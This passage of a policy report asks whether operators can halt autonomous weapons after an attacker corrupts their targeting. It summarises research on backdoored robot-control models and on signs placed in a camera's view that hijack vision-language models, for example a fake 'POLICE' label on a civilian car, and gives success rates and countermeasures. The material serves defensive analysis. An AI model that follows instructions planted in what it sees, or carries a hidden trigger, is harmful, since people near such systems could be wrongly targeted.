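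But gibberish is much less dangerous than a wrong target chosen by the attacker, and the experiment used text instead of aerial images. *BadVLA* (2025) tested something closer to a weapon, models that control simulated robot arms. It reports success rates near 100% for its triggers, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. However, its attackers had to take part in the training, which requires much more access than adding a few documents to the training data.

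*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites two other demonstrations, in which attackers hid a backdoor in one component of a robot's control software or in a small add-on that customises a model. A military that bought a clean model and customised it with a supplier's add-on might import a backdoor this way. None of this work involved a weapon.

### Signs that give a robot orders

Some robots now use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Such a model can read a sign in front of the camera and treat it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose short phrases for signs, kept the ones that misled the target model, and then searched for the most effective colours.

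The table shows how often the target model gave the attackers' intended answer on images they had not used in the search. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone lands on the unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Simulated drone picks the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
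| Driving model makes the wrong move in road images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robot car drives at an obstacle with a sign on it | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot car drives at an obstacle with a sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The wrong-car test is the closest to a targeting error. The drone had to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car, and the attackers put "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that driving forward might cause a collision, but it still gave the command to drive forward because the sign suggested that it was safe.

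Unlike these attackers, an enemy might not know the model's instructions or be able to test signs on it beforehand. The robot car was also small, and the test took place indoors. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in other physical tests. The rates fell as the camera moved away and the text became harder to read, so an attacker would need a very large sign to fool a drone flying at a kilometre.

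Attacks succeeded less often in a simpler experiment. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and added paper notes meant to redirect the robot. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only answered questions about still photographs, and the arm never moved.

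The attack succeeded against Gemini 41% of the time when the researchers spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21% for the shortest command. One might have expected more detailed orders to make the model harder to mislead.

Masking all the text in the photographs stopped every attack, but on a battlefield it would also hide markings such as "UN" or "PRESS" on a vehicle from the drone. Warning the models to ignore written instructions in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model.

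Burbano and colleagues point out that simpler recognition software lacks this weakness because it doesn't follow written instructions. A military that wanted a drone to understand complicated orders would have to accept the weakness or find a way around it.

### When the same model prepares the operator's display

A drone's camera records more than one person can watch, especially if that person supervises ten drones. A designer may therefore let the recognition model choose which pictures to send, draw a box around each target and label it, for example as "enemy truck". The model then becomes a shared element, because the fire path uses its label to pick the target and the operator uses the same label to judge whether the target is right.

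An attacker could exploit this without access to the drone's software. A pattern or sign in front of the camera could produce both the wrong target and a reassuring label, which would have the same effect as the false display described earlier.

In the test with the police car, the model chose the civilian car and cited the words written on it as the reason. An operator who read only that explanation would probably accept it, but one who saw the photograph would be much more likely to notice the trick.

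A model's explanation of its reasoning can sometimes expose an attack. When a note misled one of the models Samarakoon and colleagues tested, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note 99.9% of the time. A separate program could look for such mentions and alert the operator. This program would be less useful against a printed pattern, which gives the model nothing to mention. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also lists an attack in which a printed patch corrupts the model's written reasoning.

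Operators therefore need unprocessed pictures as well as labels, because a pattern that fools a machine usually looks to a person like an odd sticker on an ordinary car. The drone should also send a picture every time it releases a weapon, whether or not the model flagged anything. The extra pictures take up more of the radio link and the operator's attention, so one person could supervise fewer drones. An operator could also identify each target before seeing the label, which takes longer but keeps the label from influencing the judgement.

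### Do separately written programs fail together?

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with programs that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

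A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x), or theta, be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

When some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Their failures are independent only when every input is equally hard, which makes the variance zero.

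Suppose, with invented numbers, that two recognition programs each misidentify 1% of trucks. If all trucks are equally hard to identify, both programs misidentify the same truck about 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of trucks are hard, perhaps because mud covers their markings, and that each program gets half of those wrong and the rest of the trucks right. Each program still fails on 1% of trucks, but both fail on 1 in 200, 50 times as often. An enemy who knew this would make sure the drones saw muddy trucks, and both programs would then be wrong 1 time in 4.

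Critics of the experiment, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the use of several program versions, objected that the programmers were students, the development process was too loose and the acceptance tests were too weak. Professional teams might have removed many of the faults before delivery. The original claim for the method was also only that separate work would greatly reduce identical faults, not that it would make the versions fully independent.

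These are fair objections to treating "ten times" as a general figure, since it comes from one problem and one group of programmers. They don't justify assuming that programs fail independently, because professionals also find some cases harder than others. Later analyses of the same programs found that variety did help. Groups of three that voted on each answer failed much less often, on average, than a single program.

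Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the mathematics in 1989 to programs that use deliberately different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between how difficult each input is for one method and how difficult it is for the other. If a camera program tends to fail on mud and a radar program tends to fail near metal fences, the covariance may be negative, and the two will fail together even less often than independent programs would. A drone would therefore probably benefit more from a second kind of sensor than from a second team. But if both programs must agree before the drone fires, it will miss a real target whenever either program does.

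### Do attacks work on more than one AI model?

Variety seems to protect better against computed patterns than against written signs. At least among detectors, the decals of Shrestha and colleagues had little effect on most of the models they weren't designed to fool. But in the fruit-basket experiment, notes that claimed authority or told the robot not to use the correct basket worked to some extent on all three models, each made by a different company.

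Many vision-language models share a weakness to misleading text in images. *Not What You Asked For* cites a test of 99 such models in which this kind of text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

Buying a newer or bigger model may not help. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) reports that, among 12 models shown misleading signs, the larger ones were generally easier to mislead. This makes some sense, since a model that reads better will also read the attacker's sign better.

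Models from different companies also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This resembles what Knight and Leveson found, although answering multiple-choice questions is very different from identifying trucks.

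Variety still helps somewhat against signs. Qwen resisted most of the notes that fooled the other two models, and a military could require two models to agree before a drone fires. But it should test both against the same attacks before relying on the second one. An enemy who captured both models could also look for one sign that fools both.

### How nuclear regulators treat shared software

Nuclear regulators faced this problem when power plants began replacing wired safety equipment with computers. A plant may have four redundant safety channels, but if all four run the same program, one error can disable them all.

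In 1993 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adopted a policy that requires applicants to assume a common software failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, rather than calculate how likely one is, and to show that the plant would still cope. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needs a backup that is unlikely to suffer from the same error. The backup can perform the same function or protect the reactor in a different way.

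The policy also calls for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. This matters for weapons because the requirement covers both what operators see and what they can do.

Designers have some ways around these requirements. One is to use a device simple enough for engineers to test every possible combination of inputs and internal states. In 2023, the NRC's commissioners also agreed to let applicants use risk analysis to justify measures other than a different backup. Critics of the older policy had complained that backups add cost and complexity.

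Britain's Sizewell B reactor shows how far the separation can go. Its main protection system runs on computers, while its secondary system uses magnetic logic with no software, so no programming error can affect both.

A military that followed the NRC's approach would assume that every drone in the fleet misidentifies friendly trucks at the same time. It would then have to show how operators could notice the error and stop the drones without using the recognition model. It wouldn't need to estimate how often the enemy will attack.

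The comparison is limited because the NRC wrote this policy for accidental design errors and deals with cyber attacks under separate rules. A backup that satisfies the policy might therefore still be vulnerable to the same intruder. Reactor operators may also have many minutes to respond, while drone operators may have only a few.

### Planning for a flaw that nobody has found

One way a military can limit the harm an undiscovered flaw does to its fleet is to never update every drone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later promised to release such updates in stages.

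In a fleet of 50 drones, five might fly with the new software and inert munitions for two weeks before the others received the update. This would catch a fault that appears in ordinary flying. It wouldn't catch malware designed to activate only in a war, so the military might also keep ten drones permanently one version behind.

But those ten would still have every weakness that the latest update repaired. An enemy who obtained the update could compare it with the old software to find those weaknesses. When a security repair is urgent, delaying it may be more dangerous than installing it right away.

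Older versions of the same program are also a poor source of variety. NVD's *CVE-2026-26741* describes a flaw in how PX4 versions 1.12 to 1.15 switch from automatic to manual control. A fleet running a mix of those versions would have had the same flaw throughout, in a function that a pilot might use to regain control.

Using software from two separate developers offers more protection, mainly against losing the whole fleet at once. Suppose an enemy has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting a fleet's only targeting program during a war. If half the drones use a second program with the same chance of being corrupted, the enemy is nearly twice as likely to corrupt at least one program, but corrupting one affects only half the drones, so the expected number of wrongful shots stays the same.

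The worst case becomes less likely. If the two programs have no flaws in common, the chance that the enemy corrupts the whole fleet falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If a fifth of the successful attacks work on both, it falls only to about 1 in 500. Even this smaller reduction may be worthwhile, because an army can recover more easily from losing half its drones than from losing them all.

Using two different programs means the military has to pay two developers, test both programs and train its staff on both. If this leaves too little money to secure either program properly, the enemy's chances of a successful attack go up, and the variety may do more harm than good.

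Limits on ammunition, area and time work whatever the flaw is, provided that the flawed software can't change them. If a separate counter let each drone fire only once every ten minutes, the 50 armed drones in the earlier example could fire at most 50 shots in the first ten minutes, instead of 300 in three minutes. If each drone also had its own patrol zone, a friendly convoy in one zone would face one drone instead of 50. The zones would have to be far enough apart that no drone had enough fuel to reach a neighbouring zone.

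The same limits would hold during a real attack. The fleet could fire only 50 shots at an enemy column in those ten minutes, and the drones could not gather where they were most needed. Shorter flights would also leave gaps in coverage and require more launches. Drones limited to one shot every ten minutes would be almost useless for defending a base against a salvo of missiles.

None of these measures shows whether operators could stop a fleet under attack. To find out, testers would have to attack the drones' targeting and the operators' control in the same exercise. They might corrupt the targeting in half the drones, jam some of the links and put a false picture on the operators' screens, using inert munitions and giving the crew no warning. They should mainly measure how many simulated shots the fleet fires before someone halts it. The tests GAO reviewed showed that intruders could take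 over operators' terminals, but GAO's published examples don't include that count.

Such exercises take drones and crews away from other work and need skilled testers. A spy who obtained the results would have a list of the fleet's weaknesses. The exercises also give limited assurance, because even if operators halted the fleet in 30 out of 30 exercises, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. The military would have to repeat some of the exercises after every major update, because the new software might connect the two paths in a way the old software did not.

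## What do military and international rules require?

None of the main rules on autonomous weapons clearly requires that operators can still stop a weapon after an attack has corrupted its targeting. Several require a way to switch the weapon off, and several require protection against hacking. A drone could satisfy both kinds of rule even if its abort command ran through the computer that an enemy had hacked.

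### The American directive

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most here.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages the wrong people or objects | Force against the wrong people or objects, with no mention of damage |
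| Hostile outsiders | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon's operation |
| Cyber attack, jamming and spoofing | All three count as causes of failure | The same, and AI must also be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
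| Switching the weapon off | Operators need clear procedures for deactivating functions | The same, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways |

The wording on outsiders improved in 2023. An enemy who makes a drone fire wrongly and blocks the abort, but never steers it, has certainly interfered with the drone but arguably hasn't taken control of it.

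Both versions still treat the two dangers as alternatives. The 2023 text requires safeguards suited to the harm that could come from an unintended engagement "or unauthorized parties interfering" with the weapon. A developer could study unintended engagements and outside interference separately, as the analyst did in the earlier drone example, and overlook an attack that causes both.

The Department of Defense comes closest to requiring an independent stop path in its definition of a supervised weapon. The design must let operators intervene in time, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Since cyber attacks, jamming and spoofing all count as causes of failure, a drone that stops responding to its operators whenever someone hacks its main computer arguably does not meet the definition.

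This reading is reasonable, but a drone's developers could reply that the drone does have an override, that the override works in most failures, and that no design survives every attack. If they lost the argument, the drone would need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive would not prohibit it.

Some defensive supervised weapons are exempt from that review, and Pentagon guidance must require a written record of why each one qualifies. The directive requires cyber testing for all weapons it covers, but it does not specifically require testers to corrupt the targeting and then check whether the override still works.

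Dropping the 2012 rule on communications may change little in practice. The old rule was a condition for skipping senior review, so officials could apparently still approve a weapon that broke it. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode and would normally need the same approval. Neither version has a specific rule for supervised weapons that lose contact with their operators.

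Both versions require a weapon to end an engagement, or get more input from an operator, if it can't finish within the time its commanders intended. The 2023 version adds the same requirement for the area they intended. Malware could override either limit if only the main computer enforced it.

Another requirement could help an attacker. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick repairs are valuable, but an intruder who gained access to the channel that delivers them might alter both the targeting software and the abort function.

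The directive also requires developers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Engineers who use it grade software partly by whether independent safety mechanisms would have time to intervene if the software went wrong. This comes close to requiring a separate cut-off, but the standard mainly covers accidents, and a different Pentagon instruction covers cybersecurity. Safety engineers could therefore show that a cut-off still works after a software fault, and security engineers could show that the computer is hard to hack, without anyone checking whether the cut-off still works after a successful hack.

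### The missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, so the deadline was 3 September.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. It is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command and has set near-term deadlines for it in an internal memo, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

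The law firm thinks the update could radically change American policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum gives only a general idea of how. It calls for the military to adopt AI faster, but also requires that AI systems respect the chain of command and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. This covers both noticing a wrongful engagement and halting it. Robustness means a system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions. A weapon needs both controllability and robustness, but the memorandum does not require the operators' control to be robust. The new directive could fix this by requiring controllability to survive a cyber attack on the rest of the weapon.

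### Should the manufacturer be able to switch a weapon off?

The memorandum also tries to prevent AI suppliers from disabling systems that troops depend on. Officials must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" such a system.

The words about government approval may apply to the whole list or only to modifying a system. If they apply to the whole list, a company could keep a remote cut-off that officials had approved. Otherwise, no company could keep one, even with approval. Mondaq leaves those words out of its quotation, which makes the ban look absolute.

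A company's ability to disarm weapons remotely could be a useful safeguard. Suppose a company supplies the recognition software for a fleet of 50 drones and discovers that an intruder has altered it to mark friendly trucks as hostile. The intruder has also locked the operators out of their ground station. If the company can disarm the drones through a separate connection, it can stop them from attacking the trucks when the operators can't.

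But an intruder at the company could use the same connection to disarm the fleet during a battle. If the connection also delivers software updates, the intruder could change what the drones attack, which would be worse. The company itself might disable the drones during a dispute over how the military was using them. The government has good reason not to let a supplier decide whether its weapons work in a war.

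A connection that can only stop the drones from firing is much safer than one that can also change their software. It still has to block the missiles, not just switch off part of the AI. If that part recognised friendly trucks, the drones might attack more of them.

The military could get most of the benefit by running a separate cut-off itself, if it kept the keys safe. The memorandum takes the cut-off away from suppliers but does not clearly require the military to build its own.

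### Faster reviews

Even a good requirement works only if someone checks that a weapon meets it. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which include weapons that shoot drones down. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues.

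The services are also not allowed to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids wasted work, but it can let a mistake spread from one service to the others. If the first reviewers miss that a gun's aiming software and its off switch depend on the same computer, the other services may accept the gun without checking for the problem.

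It is also unclear whether a new enemy hacking method would count as a material change if the gun itself has not changed. Directive 3000.09 is clearer about weapons that need senior review. Officials may have to review a modified version of such a weapon again if it faces substantially different enemy countermeasures.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials have to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Anyone who refuses a request also has to explain why, which gives a reviewer with doubts a reason to approve it.

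Delay is risky because a base without a working defence may lose people to an attack that an imperfect weapon would have stopped. The memo does not change the rules for using these systems or authorise anyone to compromise safety, according to the Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It therefore does not reduce operators' power to intervene, but it may leave reviewers less time to find out whether operators could still intervene during an attack on the system.

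A new Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September, could make common-mode failures easier to find but also more likely. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records could help investigators discover that one model wrote both the targeting code and the abort code. But the instruction also makes reusing existing software the default across the department. Two teams could unknowingly reuse the same component, one in the targeting software and the other in the cut-off.

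Developers don't always seem to follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from 10 AI projects, which GAO published in October 2026. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon division that helps manage training in those principles had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February.

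The survey is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles are also nonbinding guidance from a 2021 memo. But if developers often neglect general guidance on monitoring, they will probably not add an independent stop path unless a rule clearly requires one.

### Other militaries

In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for military AI that are similar to the American ones. Under NATO's principles, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't specify that this must be possible while the system is under attack.

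Britain's 2022 policy allows more freedom. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which can mean either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. One reason is that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire before anyone could react. Britain also wants its military AI to be reliable, robust and secure. But if the limits were strict enough, a weapon could apparently meet the policy even if nobody could stop it after launch.

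Such limits are a reasonable alternative to an override only if an attacker can't change them, as with a missile's fuel supply.

### International rules

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The F-15E crew who steered their weapon away from a church in 1999 did what this rule requires.

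The United States has not ratified that treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to be customary law, which binds all countries. As the ICRC words it, each side must do everything feasible to cancel such an attack. Once an enemy has disabled the override, canceling may no longer be feasible. Someone could argue that a government broke the law earlier, by fielding a weapon it knew an enemy could make unstoppable. But the law does not specify how much interference an override must withstand.

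Countries have discussed more specific rules for autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. One of the 11 guiding principles they adopted in 2019 is that countries developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider cybersecurity "against hacking or data spoofing". A government could comply even if it considered a separate stop path and rejected it as too expensive.

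More than 50 countries have endorsed a separate US-led declaration, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but does not require these safeguards to work during a hack. Neither the declaration nor the guiding principles are legally binding.

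Government experts working under the UN convention made a more useful recommendation in 2023, agreeing that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These factors largely determine how much damage a weapon can do.

The experts later agreed on elements of a possible new instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's review conference in November 2026 also left the instrument's legal status open. It gave the experts two years to develop the instrument and make recommendations on that status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

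Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the convention works by consensus, so either country could block such a treaty there.

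The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Its 2021 proposals come closest to an international requirement for a way to stop the weapons, because they call for effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". To cover an attack that both makes weapons fire wrongly and blocks operators from regaining control, an agreement would also have to require that operators can still intervene after an enemy has compromised the targeting.

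### Should rules require an independent stop path?

The main argument for requiring a separate stop path is that developers otherwise have little reason to pay for one. It adds expense, weight and delay to their projects, while most of the risk of leaving it out falls on soldiers and civilians near the weapon. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem because nobody hacks the main computer during them.

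Like the US nuclear regulator's policy on software failures, a rule could make developers assume the worst, in this case that an enemy controls the targeting computer, and then show that operators can still halt the weapon. It could let engineers choose the method, such as a physical switch, as long as it passed the test.

The argument against requiring a separate cut-off is that weapons differ too much for a single rule. The drawbacks, such as the cut-off's weight and the risk that it blocks a shot troops need, matter much more for some weapons than for others. Commanders and engineers who know the weapon and the battlefield may judge these drawbacks better than officials writing a general rule. Directive 3000.09 also allows some risk, since minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

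These are good reasons not to require a separate stop path on every weapon. They are less convincing for supervised weapons that skip senior review, because such weapons are considered trustworthy partly because an operator can stop them. If one attack can defeat the operator's control, the weapon should get at least as much scrutiny as a fully autonomous one.

The Pentagon could therefore allow a supervised weapon to skip the review only if tests showed that operators could halt it after an attack on its targeting. Aegis ships would probably pass, because their firing key does not depend on the combat computer. Missiles and small one-way drones that attack only targets a person has chosen would be unaffected. Developers of a weapon that failed the tests could still ask senior officials to approve it.

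Commanders would still decide when and where to use the weapon. But they can't add a separate cut-off to a drone in the field, and they may not know that its abort command runs through the same computer as its targeting. So someone has to check for a separate cut-off before the drone reaches them.
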